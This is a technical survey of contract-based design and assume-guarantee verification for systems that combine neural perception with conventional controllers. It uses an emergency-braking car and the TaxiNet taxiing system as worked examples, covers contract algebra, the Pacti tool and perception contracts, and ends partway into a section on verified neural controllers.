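# Contract-based design for systems that combine learned and model-based components

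## Why systems mix learned and model-based parts, and why they are hard to verify together

In contract-based design, each part of a complex system has a written contract that states what the part assumes about its environment (everything outside it, including the other parts and the physical world) and what it guarantees as long as the assumption holds. The idea comes from software engineering, and researchers extended it to physical systems such as cars and aircraft, mostly from the 2000s on. More recent work applies it to systems that contain neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by an engineer.

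A learned component, usually called a "learning-enabled component" in the literature, is a part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. Most are now neural networks. A model-based component is a part that engineers design from an explicit model or specification, such as a braking controller or a filter that smooths noisy sensor readings.

### A car that brakes for obstacles

Automatic emergency braking needs both learned and model-based components. A neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from each image taken by a camera at the front of the car. A conventional controller uses this estimate and the car's speed to decide when and how hard to brake. The actuator, in this case the brake hardware, slows the car, which changes the next image, and the loop repeats. Researchers use several versions of this system as test cases. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception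 Models and Control* (2019), the network draws a box around each traffic cone in the image, and the size of the box gives the distance. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), the network only detects whether an obstacle is present, and the controller chooses between no braking, light braking and full braking.

The controller is the easy part to reason about because its job follows from the physics of stopping. At a given speed, and with brakes of a given strength, the car needs a certain length of road to stop. An engineer can write down the controller's rule and what it is supposed to achieve, then prove that the rule achieves it if the distance it is given is correct. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that engineers can build conventional software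 and hardware to ultra-high reliability, though not trivially, because specifications for them exist.

Nobody can write comparable rules for the network's job. An obstacle may be a lorry at dusk, a cyclist half hidden by a parked van or a mattress on the road, and no list of conditions on pixel values covers them all. Bensalem and colleagues give two reasons for using machine learning in a safety-critical application: the function is impossible to program by hand, and a trained model can do well on new data. However, they think learned models are unlikely to become as reliable as conventional parts, because specifications are missing, the learning process is complex, and in practice people easily find failures in neural networks.

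The learned and model-based parts depend on each other for safety. In the braking system described in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), the car brakes once the estimated distance falls below a threshold. If the estimate is wrong, the car may not brake at all, or may brake too late to avoid a collision. This can happen even when the controller follows its rule, so verifying the controller alone does not prove that the car is safe.

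### Verification and testing

Engineers have two broad ways to check that a system does what it should. One is testing, which means running the system, or a simulation of it, in chosen situations and comparing its behavior with the specification. A test can reveal a fault, but passing it is evidence about other situations only to the extent that they resemble the one tested.

Formal verification aims at a single proof that covers all situations. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists its inputs as a model of the system, a model of its environment and a precise statement of the property to check. The output is a yes or a no. A no typically comes with a counterexample, a trace (the sequence of states during one run) that ends in a violation, which engineers can use to find the fault. Chip designers rely on such methods routinely, and programmers use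 them to find bugs and security holes. Seshia and colleagues also count as formal verification some simulation methods that make a best-effort search for violations. These methods are useful in industry, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

Incer Romeo (2022) also points out in *The Algebra of Contracts* that an analysis may not represent real behaviour if the model matches reality poorly. For example, if the modelled car brakes harder than the real one, a proof that the model stops in time doesn't show that the real car will.

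For the braking car, a verifier would ideally check the network, controller, vehicle and road together to prove that the car never hits an obstacle. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, judged that verifying an autonomous system as a whole is "likely intractable". Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still report severe scaling and specification problems when engineers apply formal verification directly to large models.

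### Why checking the whole car at once fails

Neural networks are hard to verify partly because of the number of possible inputs and the size of the networks. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the example that Păsăreanu and colleagues use, consists of 1.8 million colour values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible pictures has more than four million digits. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A proof has to cover them all, so verification tools reason about whole regions of inputs at once, but the effort grows steeply with the size of the network. Even for simple networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. According to Bensalem and colleagues, methods that check a network's resistance to small disturbances are limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of input values that may vary.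 They add that traditional verification already struggles with programs of several thousand lines, while modern networks typically have millions or billions of neurons.

The rest of the car makes verification harder. A proof about the whole loop must follow each image through the network to the controller, to the brakes and on to the next image, for as long as the manoeuvre lasts. The controller switches between separate modes while the car moves continuously, so they need different mathematics, and Păsăreanu and colleagues expect the combined model to be too large to verify even without any learning in it. The environment is also hard to model. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables that matter in rush-hour city traffic. To be cautious, engineers usually model an environment that includes more behaviour than can really happen, but here that produces too many false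 alarms. If pedestrians in the model can appear from nowhere one metre ahead of the bumper, every braking system fails the check.

Some current work simplifies verification by replacing the camera with a generative network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) does this for an image-based emergency braking system, using a second network to generate images from the true distance and four small random numbers. The verifier then has to consider only a distance, a speed and those four numbers instead of every possible picture. This is a sensible simplification, but the resulting proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, and it does not show that a real camera on a wet night would produce similar ones.

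**Correct perception has no formal definition.** Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would need a property to check. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned parts, calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects, and leave the question open.

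Distance estimation is also hard to specify formally. One can require the estimate to lie within, say, a metre of the truth, but a formal version of that requirement has to define "every image that shows an obstacle at this distance", and no one has a formula that picks those images out of all possible arrays of pixels. If engineers had such a formula, they would hardly need the network. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) met this difficulty in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* with a network from Audi that computes the next point for a car to steer towards. They name describing the inputs as a main obstacle to verification, along with the number of neurons.

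A model's high benchmark score does not establish that the complete system behaves correctly. Zheng and colleagues stress that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they move. If two networks have the same average error, but one misjudges obstacles too far away to require braking yet and the other misjudges them at the distance where the controller must act, only the second is likely to cause a crash.

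Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of trying to specify the network exactly. For example, the requirement "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to formalise and does not refer to the network. *VERIFAI* takes this approach, analysing perception within the full loop against a system-level requirement. This establishes what to check, but a proof would still have to cover the whole car, and its size makes that difficult.

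Even if a team proves the whole car safe, the network will probably change afterwards. Developers collect images that it handled badly, add them to the training data and train it again. Bensalem and colleagues describe the engineering of learned components as iterative, with continuous improvement as its goal. Conventional software changes too, but an engineer can often tell which functions an edit affects. Retraining can change very many of a network's parameters at once, and nothing ensures that the new version will still be right on the images that the old one got right. The earlier proof applies only to the old network. Because it treated the network, controller and vehicle as a single system, the team loses all of it, including what it had established about the unchanged controller. Test results for the whole car become much weaker evidence for the same reason.

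Seshia and colleagues anticipated this, noting that verification must either allow for future changes in the learner or proceed step by step as the system changes. The European project FOCETA also had the stated aim of avoiding complete re-verification, which means repeating all proofs and tests after a change. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes the project as joining learned and model-based components through contracts.

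### The contract idea

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains contracts using the example of a courier in Paris. The client provides a package weighing at most five kilograms, with no side longer than two metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours. Each side's obligation is the other side's benefit. The limits protect both, because the client knows what to expect and the courier has no obligation to deliver a package that exceeds them.

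In the braking car, the network's contract might guarantee that the estimated distance is within a certain margin of the true distance, assuming daylight, a clean lens and an obstacle within a certain range. The controller's contract would then take that guarantee as an assumption, along with a certain braking force, and guarantee that the car stops in time.

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines the contracts. In the simplest form that Păsăreanu and colleagues give, one first shows that a component achieves the system's requirement under some assumption about everything else, and then that everything else satisfies the assumption. The requirement then holds for the whole system, even though nobody has built a model of the whole. In real loops, each part depends on the other, because the network's estimates determine how the car brakes, and the braking determines which images the network receives.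 Proofs for such circular cases usually use induction over time, showing that if both contracts have held up to this moment, each ensures that the other holds at the next moment.

This division helps with all the difficulties above, though not equally. Engineers can check the controller with a tool for software, the vehicle's motion with a tool for continuous dynamics, and the network with methods suited to networks. The network's contract needs to state only what the controller relies on, a margin on one number, rather than define fully what it means to see an obstacle. After retraining, the team rechecks the network against its contract and, if it passes, keeps the results for the other parts.

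The hard part is still to show that real images in real daylight lead to estimates within the margin, because the network's guarantee refers to the true distance. Contracts separate this problem from the others but do not solve it. Finding assumptions and guarantees that fit together is typically difficult manual work, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it the main challenge of the approach. Zheng and colleagues warn that a written contract for a learned component documents what its designers expect but does not yet guarantee it.

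### From software routines to physical systems

Incer Romeo traces the task of proving programs correct to a three-page document from 1949, in which Alan Turing proposed that the programmer write down definite assertions that someone else could check one at a time. Some twenty years later, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare turned this idea into a logic. Its basic statements have the form "if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another will hold afterwards."

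Meyer built these conditions into a programming language, Eiffel, where each routine has a precondition that the caller must satisfy and a postcondition that the routine must deliver. He opposed defensive programming, the habit of having every routine check everything just in case, because redundant checks make software more complex and so add new places for things to go wrong. Under a contract, only one party is responsible for each condition, so a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Faults in the car can be assigned the same way. If mud covers the lens and the estimate is wildly off, the network has not broken its contract, and the engineers have to look for the fault in whatever was supposed to keep the lens clean or detect the mud.

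Preconditions and postconditions suit a program that starts, computes and stops. A brake controller keeps exchanging signals with its environment for as long as the car is on, so its contract must also cover its behaviour while it runs. Computer scientists came to this problem through concurrent programs that interfere with one another. Rely/guarantee rules added conditions on the interference a routine tolerates and on its own use of shared data. From the late 1970s, Leslie Lamport worked on specifications that separate a component's duties from its assumptions, and with Martín Abadi he supplied a principle for combining two such specifications. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) dates the boom in contracts for computer-controlled physical systems to the 2000s, when Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger popularised theories of component interfaces. Werner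 Damm added that one component may need several specifications at once, such as for function, timing and power consumption.

Industry also had a reason to be interested, because carmakers assemble subsystems from suppliers who use different design methods and hardware, and problems often surface late, during integration. In a 2008 VDC Research survey reproduced by Benveniste and colleagues, 63 per cent of the automotive industry's integration, testing and verification tasks ran late. Benveniste and colleagues attribute this partly to assumptions that designers make about other parts of the system but don't write down, so nobody can check them. A carmaker that uses a neural network has a similar problem, except that even the supplier cannot say exactly what the network does.

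Few studies of contract-based design propose contracts for learned components. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems*, Okumus, Ramic and Kugele (2025) searched three databases in July 2023 and analysed 288 studies, of which only two proposed contracts for components based on deep learning or reinforcement learning. That count is certainly too low, because it omits the 2018 proposal by Păsăreanu and colleagues and the work of Cheng and colleagues on the Audi network, both of which use assume-guarantee reasoning. Okumus and colleagues also note that industry has not widely adopted contract-based design even for conventional software, despite its long theoretical history.

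## How contracts are defined, connected and compared

The rules for combining contracts refer only to how components behave, so they apply equally to a neural network and a brake controller. In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007), Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone set out most of the rules below for SPEEDS, a European project on designing systems with parts from many suppliers. *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) traces the algebra to earlier work by Negulescu, who developed it for concurrent programs under the name "process spaces".

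### Components as sets of behaviours

A behaviour is a history of every variable in the system. In the braking car, it records at every moment of one run the true distance to the obstacle, the estimated distance, the speed, the brake command, the light and anything else that matters. A component is the set of behaviours possible with that component in place. The network's set excludes behaviours in which the estimate differs from what the network would compute from the image, but it does not restrict the brakes. Connecting two components leaves only the behaviours that both allow, which is the intersection of their sets, M1 ∩ M2.

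Assumptions and guarantees are sets of behaviours too. A contains every behaviour in which the assumption holds, and G every behaviour in which the guarantee holds. A component M satisfies the contract (A, G) when

M ∩ A ⊆ G

This means that whenever M's behavior fits the assumption, the guarantee also holds. If the network's contract assumes daylight and guarantees an error of at most 3 m, a single 4 m error by day breaks the contract, but a 10 m error at night does not.

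An equivalent condition is M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains the behaviours that violate the assumption. So G ∪ ¬A is the largest set of behaviours that a component can have without breaking the contract. A contract is saturated if its guarantee includes all of these behaviours. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A saturates any contract without changing which components satisfy it or which environments it accepts.

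Saturation is needed because contracts with the same meaning can otherwise look different. For a network whose contract assumes daylight, the guarantees "an error of at most 3 m" and "an error of at most 3 m, or it is not daylight" are equivalent. Comparing the two guarantees directly would wrongly make the first contract look stricter. The simple formulas for connecting and comparing contracts are correct only for saturated contracts.

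Under this definition, a component with no behaviours satisfies every contract. Similarly, a model of the network that leaves out foggy images can't violate any guarantee about fog. In their 2007 report, Benveniste and colleagues rule this out by separating the variables a component controls from those it doesn't, and requiring the component to have some behaviour for every possible history of the variables it doesn't control. The network therefore has to respond to every sequence of images, including kinds missing from its training data. In their 2018 monograph, Benveniste and colleagues call a contract consistent if some component can implement it, and compatible if some environment can meet its assumption.

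### Three contracts for the braking car

Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and full braking slows it by 8 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400/16 = 25 m. The network produces a distance estimate every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 2 m. Each estimate may be off by up to 3 m in either direction. The controller commands full braking as soon as an estimate is 30 m or less. For simplicity, the example assumes that the network and the brakes respond instantly.

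The threshold is the sum of the three distances, 25 + 2 + 3 = 30 m. This is high enough because the estimate in the last image before the controller brakes was above 30 m, so the true distance was above 27 m. By the next image the car is 2 m closer, which leaves more than the 25 m it needs to stop. A threshold of 29 m would be too low, because the network could estimate 29.1 m at a true distance of 26.1 m. The controller would then brake only at 24.1 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at almost 4 m/s.

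Each part's contract can now be written down:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Daylight and a clean lens | Every 0.1 s, an estimate within 3 m of the true distance to an obstacle in view |
| Controller | Estimates within 3 m every 0.1 s, a speed of at most 20 m/s, and an obstacle at least 27 m away when it comes into view | Full braking starts with at least 25 m left and continues until the car stops |
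| Vehicle | Full braking starts with at least 25 m left and continues, the speed is at most 20 m/s, and the road is dry | The car stops before it reaches the obstacle |

The controller needs the assumption about 27 m because an obstacle may come into view just after the camera has taken an image. The car then travels up to 2 m before the next image, which leaves 25 m. The 3 m error doesn't add to the 27 m, because at that distance or less even the longest possible estimate is no more than 30 m, so the controller brakes at the first image that shows the obstacle.

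The network, controller and vehicle cannot guarantee where an obstacle first appears, since that depends on bends, hills and other traffic. If a lorry changes lane and reveals a broken-down car 20 m ahead, the braking car will hit it even though all three satisfy their contracts.

### Composition

Composition gives the contract for two connected components. For saturated contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2), the result is

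- guarantee: G1 ∩ G2
- assumption: (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

The pair provides both guarantees. Its environment has to satisfy both assumptions, except in behaviours that the two components together rule out. This exception allows one component to satisfy another's assumption. Without it, the environment would have to keep the estimates accurate, even though the network guarantees this.

The first composition joins the network and the controller. Its assumption includes every behaviour with daylight, a clean lens, a speed of at most 20 m/s and an obstacle that comes into view at 27 m or more. If the estimates are accurate, both components' assumptions hold, so the behaviour belongs to A1 ∩ A2. If they are inaccurate, the network's guarantee has failed, so the behaviour belongs to ¬(G1 ∩ G2), which the composed assumption also includes. The environment therefore no longer has to ensure accuracy.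 Since the network and the controller both keep their guarantees, braking starts with at least 25 m left.

Adding the vehicle removes its assumption about the brake command in the same way. The contract for the whole car then assumes daylight, a clean lens, a dry road, a speed of at most 20 m/s, and an obstacle at least 27 m away when it comes into view. It guarantees that the car never hits a stationary obstacle.

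The formula would give a wrong answer for unsaturated contracts. Suppose the network makes a 10 m error at night, which its contract permits. Its unsaturated guarantee is only "within 3 m", so this behaviour lies outside G1 ∩ G2. The formula would therefore add the behaviour to the composed assumption, and the behaviour would violate the composed contract even though no part had broken its own contract. After saturation, the network's guarantee includes all behaviours at night, and the composed assumption correctly excludes this one.

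Benveniste and colleagues prove in the 2007 report that if two components satisfy their own contracts, the connected pair satisfies the composed contract. Suppliers can therefore work separately, and the company that builds the controller needs to see only the network's contract.

### Refinement, conjunction and quotient

A carmaker that wants to replace a component needs to know whether the new one's contract is good enough. Contract (A1, G1) refines (A2, G2) when

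A1 ⊇ A2 and G1 ⊆ G2

One contract refines another if it accepts at least every environment that the other accepts and guarantees at least as much. A contract that limits a network's error to 2 m by day refines the one in the table, and so does a contract that limits it to 3 m both by day and at dusk. A contract that limits the error to 2 m by day but only in dry weather does not, because it adds an assumption. If a new part's contract refines the old part's contract, the composed contract for the whole system also refines the old composed contract. Engineers rely on this property when they retrain a network.

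Conjunction combines two contracts for the same component. Suppose that a network must keep its error within 3 m by day and within 5 m at night with the headlights on. The combined contract has

- assumption: A1 ∪ A2
- guarantee: G1 ∩ G2

It accepts daylight as well as night with headlights, and each limit applies in its own conditions. Saturation matters here too, because without it the guarantees would require an error within 3 m even at night. The guarantee has the same formula as in composition, but the assumption differs because a single component must now handle both situations.

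Merging, a related operation, suits requirements that must hold at the same time. For example, the network's accuracy might depend on a clean lens and its speed on a cool processor. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines merging so that the environment must satisfy both assumptions, while under conjunction it only has to satisfy at least one.

The quotient gives the contract of a missing component. Let (A, G) be the contract that the whole system must satisfy and (A′, G′) the contract of the parts that already exist. For saturated contracts, the quotient is

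- assumption: A ∩ G′
- guarantee: (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)

The missing component can rely on the whole system's assumption and the existing parts' guarantee. It must provide the system's guarantee and whatever the existing parts assume. The last term only saturates the contract.

This formula is useful because, as *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) states, a contract for the missing part achieves the system's contract if and only if it refines the quotient. The quotient is therefore the least demanding contract that works. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) describes it as the counterpart of composition, roughly as division undoes multiplication. Engineers who already have contracts for the whole car, the controller and the vehicle can use the quotient to find out what they need from the network.

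### A machine-checked version of the rules

Mistakes in formulas like these are easy to make and hard to spot. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) rewrote the theory in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that saturation does not change what satisfies a contract and that refinement means safe replacement. They also proved that conjunction gives the least strict contract that refines both originals, and that composition gives the tightest contract that connected components are sure to satisfy. The article's printed definition of conjunction swaps union and intersection, but the Coq code has them right.

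Kastenbaum and colleagues do not prove results for the quotient, and they prove only part of what they wanted for components with different sets of variables. Their composition operator doesn't check whether any component can implement the resulting contract, or whether any environment can meet its assumption. They tried the theory on a simple logic of true and false statements, and left for later work the logics that describe physical motion.

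### When two contracts depend on each other

In the braking example, each part relies only on earlier parts of the chain. Suppose the car can also steer around obstacles. The network is accurate only if the car does not swerve, because swerving blurs the images. The car does not swerve only if the network is accurate, because false estimates make the controller steer around things that aren't there. Each contract now assumes what the other guarantees, so the two contracts alone do not establish that either guarantee holds.

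This conclusion is wrong because both components can satisfy their contracts in a run where the estimates are inaccurate and the car swerves. The network's contract requires accurate estimates only if the car does not swerve, and the controller's contract requires it to prevent swerving only if the estimates are accurate.

The composition formula correctly allows for this. The combined guarantee, G1 ∩ G2, contains the runs in which the estimates are accurate and the car doesn't swerve, but also the runs in which the estimates are inaccurate and the car swerves. The combined assumption excludes the second group, so the environment has to prevent those runs. If the network and the controller alone determine the accuracy of the estimates and the steering, no environment can do this, and the two contracts are incompatible under the definition in the 2007 report.

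The problem is that these contracts judge each run as a whole. A swerve in the tenth second excuses an inaccurate estimate in the fifth, even though the estimate came first and may have caused the swerve. The repair is to make each promise depend only on what has already happened:

- **Network:** each estimate is accurate if the car has not swerved up to that moment.
- **Controller:** the car does not swerve before the next image if all estimates so far have been accurate.

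These conditions must be part of the guarantees. If "the car never swerves" remained the network's assumption, saturation would again allow every error in any run that contains a swerve, and the timing would have no effect.

Now suppose that the car is driving straight when the camera takes its first image. The network's first estimate is then accurate, so the controller keeps the car from swerving before the second image. The second estimate is therefore accurate too. By induction, every later estimate is accurate and the car never swerves.

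The repaired contracts are stricter than the originals, so the engineers have more to prove about each part. The argument also depends on the order of events. If an estimate could depend on a swerve that it was causing at the same instant, there would be no first failure to rule out. This kind of induction also works only for requirements that fail at a definite moment. If the requirement is that something eventually happens, two components can wait for each other forever without either being the first to fail. *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress* (Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton, 2010) gives a condition under which circular reasoning is valid for checking refinement, and applies it to a communication protocol that has to make progress as well as stay safe.

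### What Pacti computes

Using the exact formulas by hand soon becomes impractical. Each operation produces a longer expression than the contracts it started from, and the result still includes internal signals that can't be seen from outside the system. Several earlier tools check whether a designer's contracts fit together, but Incer and colleagues found them little help in computing the contract of a whole system or of a missing part. Their program, Pacti, computes composition, quotient and merging, and checks refinement.

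Pacti requires each contract to list its inputs and outputs. Assumptions may mention only inputs, while guarantees may mention both. Incer and colleagues illustrate composition with two components connected in series. The first assumes that its input is at most 2 and guarantees that its output is no larger than its input. The second assumes that its input is at most 1 and makes the same guarantee. Pacti computes that the first component's input must be at most 1, since the second might otherwise receive a value above 1. The composed contract guarantees that the final output is no larger than the first input, and it does not mention the signal between the two components.

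To remove internal signals, Pacti sometimes has to return a looser contract than the exact composition, or a stricter one than the exact quotient. Both are safe, because a system that satisfies the exact composition also satisfies a looser contract, and a part that satisfies a stricter contract than the quotient will still work. However, Pacti may fail to confirm a good design, or the contract it returns for a missing part may be stricter than necessary.

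The 2023 version accepts only linear inequalities, in which variables are multiplied by fixed numbers and added together. It can express an error of at most 3 m, as one upper and one lower limit, but not the general rule for stopping distance, which contains the square of the speed. An engineer could replace the rule with a linear one that requires 1.25 m of road for every metre per second of speed. This gives the correct 25 m at 20 m/s and is safe at lower speeds, but at 10 m/s it requires 12.5 m when the car needs only 6.25 m.

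Pacti also does not allow two components to be composed if each one's output feeds the other and both components' assumptions depend on those signals. The original contracts in the swerving example have this form. Rejecting them is safer than accepting a circular argument, but the designer then has to rewrite them. The order in which a designer connects components can also matter, because Pacti drops an output from the contract once another component has used it as an input.

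Until recently, Pacti could not describe how requirements unfold over time. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) added contracts that can specify what holds at the start, what holds at every step and what must keep happening. They tested the new version, using mostly illustrative numbers, on an emergency braking system with a supervisor that issues speed commands, a vehicle that follows them to within 0.5 m/s, and a component that predicts the remaining distance.

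When Pacti composed these contracts, it added an assumption that none of them contained, that the road counts as clear only if the obstacle is at least 20 m away. Without this assumption, the supervisor could treat the road as clear with an obstacle 16 m away and command a speed of 1.6 m/s, but the vehicle's contract assumes at least 2 m/s in moving mode. Since the model treats every distance above 15 m as clear, the composed contract excludes distances between 15 m and 20 m. A car approaching a stationary obstacle would normally pass through that range, so the contracts need changing before anyone could use them.

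Narter and colleagues also used the quotient to derive a contract for the supervisor from a safety requirement and the vehicle's contract. One condition was that the commanded speed in metres per second must never exceed the distance in metres minus 1.5. This leaves 1 m of clearance after the next one-second step, plus 0.5 m for the vehicle's error in following the command. The original supervisor met the derived contract. Pacti computed the composition and the quotient in about a second in total.

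Larger problems can take far longer. In one set of tests, removing two internal variables took 0.06 seconds, removing six took 27 seconds, and removing eight took more than ten minutes. The results are often approximate. In random tests with non-trivial answers, the method matched the exact answer in 35.3 per cent of cases when it had to make a condition stricter and in 78.6 per cent when it had to make one looser, although it never gave an unsafe answer. If the new version fails to confirm that one contract refines another, the refinement may still hold. The braking example treats the measured distance as an external input, so it has no contract for the camera or for any network that interprets the images.

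## Deriving a network's contract from the system requirement

In the braking example, the network's contract limits its error to 3 m, but the example gives no reason for choosing 3 m over 1 m or 6 m. Someone picked the number and set the controller's threshold to suit it.

A more direct requirement, such as "recognises obstacles correctly", doesn't help, because nobody can write it as a formula over pixels. The pixels may not determine whether an obstacle is present, since a life-size photograph of a lorry on a hoarding can produce nearly the same values as a real lorry.

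Researchers have therefore started from the requirement for the whole system. They work out what the conventional parts contribute and what the network must still provide. This gives a condition on distances, angles or speeds, so nobody has to define an obstacle in pixels.

### Working backwards in the braking car

At 20 m/s, the car has to start braking at least 25 m before the obstacle, and the camera takes an image every 2 m. The controller starts full braking at the first distance estimate of 30 m or less and keeps braking until the car stops. The car therefore stops in time if and only if the network produces at least one estimate of 30 m or less before the true distance drops below 25 m.

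This condition is much looser than a 3 m limit. At a true distance of 26 m, an estimate of 5 m is acceptable although it is 21 m too short. At 60 m, every estimate is acceptable. A slightly stricter version is easier to test because it applies to single images. It requires the estimate to be at most 30 m whenever the true distance is between 25 m and 27 m. At least one image always falls in that range.

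The condition also allows a network that outputs 10 m for every image, which would make the car brake hard even for obstacles on the horizon. The network's contract omits anything that the system requirement omits, and this requirement covers only collisions. If the engineers add that the car must not brake fully for anything more than 50 m away, the contract gains the condition that the network's estimate must exceed 30 m for any obstacle beyond that distance.

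### The weakest assumption on a perception network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues automated this kind of calculation in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). Their test case was TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

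The inputs to the method are these two limits and finite models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. The network, the camera and the weather do not appear at all. In the simplest model, the aircraft's position is left, middle or right, with boundaries 2.7 m either side of the line, and its heading is left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The network therefore has nine possible outputs. The calculation runs as follows:

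1. Check that the system is safe if every estimate is correct. Any failure at this stage is a fault in the controller or the aircraft model, and engineers can fix it first.
2. Allow every estimate in every position, as if the network could be arbitrarily wrong.
3. Mark the states that break a limit and work backwards. A state also counts as a failure if the aircraft can get from it to a failure before the network has another chance to produce an estimate.
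4. Merge all runs that look the same at the network's interface. If any of them ends in failure, the whole sequence counts as a failure.
5. Leave sequences that the model can never produce unrestricted, and delete the failures. What remains is the contract.

Păsăreanu and colleagues call the result the weakest assumption. Every network that satisfies it keeps the modelled aircraft safe, and every network that keeps the modelled aircraft safe satisfies it. For an aircraft in the middle or on the right, it amounts to this:

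| True position and heading | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, pointing straight | Any | All 9 |
| Middle, pointing right | Straight or left | 6 of 9 |
| Right, pointing straight | Straight or left | 6 of 9 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 of 9 |

The conditions on the left are the mirror image. Wrong estimates are often acceptable because the controller has only three commands and gives each one for three different estimates. For example, if the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network may also place it in the middle pointing right, or on the right pointing straight, because the controller turns left in all three cases.

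TaxiNet's published error rates for its nine outputs are more informative than its average error, which Păsăreanu's talk slides, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give as about 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees over 11,108 images. If errors in position and heading are independent, as the published model assumes, the network gets both correct only 31 per cent of the time when the aircraft is on the left and pointing left, and equally often when it is on the right and pointing right. But 97 per cent of its estimates are acceptable in the first case and only 74 per cent in the second, so the share of dangerous estimates is almost nine times as high on the right.

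The contracts stay much smaller than the model as the model becomes finer. With three position intervals, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the contract has 7. With 101 intervals, which give 303 possible estimates, the model has 92,709 states and the contract has 301. A laptop computed the larger contract in 82 seconds.

The full contract concerns sequences of estimates, so engineers need sequences of images to test it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also extract conditions like those in the table, which apply to one image at a time. These conditions are stricter than the full contract, so a network that satisfies all of them also satisfies the contract. The team's industrial partner uses them to help define the network's requirements. The researchers left for future work the idea of training a network to meet these conditions, which are looser targets than the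 exact position.

### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption depends only on the rest of the system, so engineers find out whether their network can meet it only after deriving it. Perception contracts combine the same top-down reasoning with data about a particular network.

A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates that the network may produce there. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

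- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's actual estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement even if the estimates are arbitrary members of M(x).

Larger sets make conformance easier, because they leave more room for error, but they make correctness harder to prove. In the braking car, M(26) could contain every distance up to 30 m and still be correct. If the network sometimes estimates 33 m when the true distance is 26 m, no perception contract can meet both conditions with the current network and controller.

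To build a contract, Li and colleagues run the perception software in many simulated states and conditions and compare its estimates with the truth. They fit one function for the typical estimate in each state and another for the radius around it that contains a chosen share of the estimates. They then analyse the controller and the vehicle with M in place of the perception software. If the requirement fails, their algorithm narrows the states or environments that the contract covers and fits a new contract. If the fitted contracts converge as assumed, the algorithm ends with either a contract that proves the requirement or an environment in which the system fails.

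The analysis can start from a very rough overestimate of the reachable states and then use the contract to prove a much more precise result. This avoids circularity, even though M has to cover every state that the system can reach and those states depend on the estimates.

Earlier perception contracts covered simple lane keeping. Li and colleagues applied theirs to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 m out on a 3-degree slope, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. They say the perception software in both was far too complex for tools that verify neural networks. They found environments in which each system provably meets its requirement, given the contract. They also found conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the vision-based system unsafe, and they found actual violations for the landing system.

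Narrowing the environment matters because a network's errors vary with conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. A single contract for both would need sets large enough for the worse condition, and those might be too large to prove anything. Using a separate contract for each condition can preserve the proof for bright conditions.

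The proof is about M, and the link between M and the real network is statistical. Li and colleagues accept that real perception will not conform perfectly, so they aim for a chosen rate of conformance. By their formula, about 23,000 samples give 99 per cent confidence that the true rate is at most one percentage point below the measured rate. The formula applies to a contract fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so engineers would need fresh samples to confirm the rate.

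### Contracts for neural controllers

A network can also replace the controller, so that it receives physical quantities such as distance and speed and outputs a command. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that derives a contract for such a network from an existing proof about the physical system. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a language for reasoning about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It covers a control envelope, a rule that describes every choice a safe controller may make instead of prescribing one.

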